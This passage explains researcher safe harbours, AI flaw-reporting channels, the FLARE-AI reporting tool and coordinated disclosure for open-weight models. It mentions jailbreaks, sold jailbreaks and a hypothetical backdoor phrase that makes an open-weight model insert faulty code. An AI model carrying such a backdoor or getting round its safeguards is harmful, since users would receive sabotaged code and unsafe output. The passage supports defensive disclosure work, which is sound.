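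Longpre and colleagues report that these risks also affect which models people study. Many researchers chose Meta's Llama because they could run it on their own machines, where nobody could close their account. They still had to accept a licence, and Llama 2's ends a user's rights if they use the model's output in a lawsuit over intellectual property.

### The proposed safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues want developers to make two promises. One, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue. A company would treat good-faith research as authorised, waive the terms of service that forbid it, and make no copyright claim against researchers for bypassing protections. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

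The technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts. A company would try not to penalise researchers, would let them appeal against suspensions and would restore accounts it had closed by mistake. It would also run a research access programme with independent review of applications.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covers, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

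One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on what people did, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who sold a jailbreak instead of reporting it would have no defence. Judging conduct afterwards works well for lawsuits, which come months later, but less well for account bans, because a company that sees someone extracting instructions for a weapon has to decide immediately whether to stop them.

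One proposal is for universities or non-profits to approve researchers in advance, give them access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. Another is for companies to suspend accounts as usual but hear appeals through a transparent process. Advance approval would stop most mistaken bans, but a research key would also identify its user as an auditor. Anyone checking whether a company has swapped models needs an ordinary account, so a fair appeal is more useful to them.

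A safe harbour also has legal limits. A company can waive its own claims but can't protect a researcher from prosecution. In some places, generating certain images is a crime even to test a safeguard, and only a government can create an exception.

In March 2024, several developers offered some protection, but mostly for traditional security research, such as finding ways into other people's accounts. Meta and Anthropic kept the "sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, which left researchers dependent on a company their findings might embarrass. OpenAI went furthest. After reading a draft of the proposal, it extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though the exact scope remained unclear. These policies may have changed since, so an auditor should read the current one before starting.

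### Getting a finding to the right people

A researcher who finds a flaw in an AI system often has no obvious place to send it. Shayne Longpre of MIT, who led the safe harbour paper, says that people either email the developer and hear nothing more or post the flaw on social media. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes his team's proposal for a standard report form, safe harbours for researchers, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass reports on and track what developers did about them.

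The centre, the most ambitious part, would be useful because AI flaws often transfer between systems. A prompt that defeats one company's model may also defeat its competitors' models, especially if the models were trained on similar data. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) explains how such a centre could use tags to route reports. For instance, Meta could subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency could subscribe to any tagged as affecting cybersecurity.

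*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 12 existing channels. In the table, a vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, a hazard is any condition that could lead to harm, and an incident is something that has already happened.

| Channel | Systems covered | What it accepts | Anonymous reports? | Fields on the form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Its own | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 9–20 |
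| Google's AI bug bounty | Its own | Vulnerabilities | No | 10–12 |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Its own | Vulnerabilities | No | 7 |
| OpenAI's content report form | Its own | Safety incidents | No | 12–15 |
| CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon | Any | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 23–29 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Any | Security incidents | No | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | Incidents | No | 53 |
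| AVID, a vulnerability database | Any | Vulnerabilities, hazards | No | 13–19 |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Any | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents already reported | No | 10 |
| AI Incident Database | Any | All three | Yes | 19 |
| AIAAIC | Any | All three | No | 10 |
| OECD | Any | All three | No | 29 |

Someone who wanted to report a jailbreak that works on Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT would have to complete at least three forms, and a fourth to involve CERT/CC. The required fields come to about 30. Many AI researchers the survey team spoke to did not know these channels existed. The channels also don't accept every kind of report. Google recognises four kinds of prompt attack but covers only three in its bounty programme, and it sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere. Several of these forms would be no use to the researcher with the Polish medical advice, because she has not found a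 security hole or, as far as she knows, an incident.

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers tell competitors about flaws they probably share. Competition discourages it, because a developer that quietly fixes a problem gains an advantage over one that doesn't know about it.

The team's solution is FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that turns one form into a report for many recipients. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. Three opening questions ask whether harm has already occurred, whether someone could exploit the flaw on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing or sending such material can itself be a crime, so the tool doesn't accept it and directs people to the proper authorities. For other flaws, the reporter chooses the recipients, and the tool doesn't keep a copy of the report.

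The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several organisations have committed to receiving reports. The team had not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. The tool also can't make a developer fix anything. A researcher's best leverage is still the right to publish once the agreed period ends. OpenAI's selected assessors gave up part of that right in exchange for access.

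### A flaw in weights that people have already copied

Coordinated disclosure developed around software bugs, which have a name, an owner and usually a fix, but a flaw in an open-weight model may have none of these in a useful form.

| | The Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL | A backdoor in an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | One number used everywhere, CVE-2014-0160 | Separate entries in several databases, if anyone files them |
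| Owner | The OpenSSL project | The original developer, and everyone who has modified or hosts a copy |
| Fix | A few lines of code | Further training, which may change other behaviour |
| Finding affected systems | Check the version number | A hash identifies exact copies but not modified ones |

Suppose a researcher discovers that a phrase makes a popular open-weight model insert faulty code. She tells the developer, which trains a repaired version within 90 days. Thousands of people have already downloaded the old weights, which don't update automatically, and some have fine-tuned them for their own products. OpenSSL's users also had to install a new version, but they could do so without rebuilding their own software from scratch. A company that fine-tuned the flawed model may have to repeat its training on the repaired one and test the result again.

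The 90-day delay therefore protects fewer people. If the researcher publishes the phrase, anyone can use it against the old copies, but if she doesn't, the companies running those copies may never learn that they have a problem. A sensible compromise is to tell large hosts and model libraries first, because they can block the phrase with a filter while they replace the model. She could then publish a list of the affected versions before she publishes the phrase. This would miss private copies, whose owners she can't identify.

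Tags could help if every modified model carried an accurate record of what it was built from. A company using a descendant of Llama 3.3 could then subscribe to reports about the original. FLARE-AI does not yet handle flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future versions. Even a complete list of copies wouldn't help when people have deliberately trained away a model's refusals, because only they could repair their copies and they don't want to.
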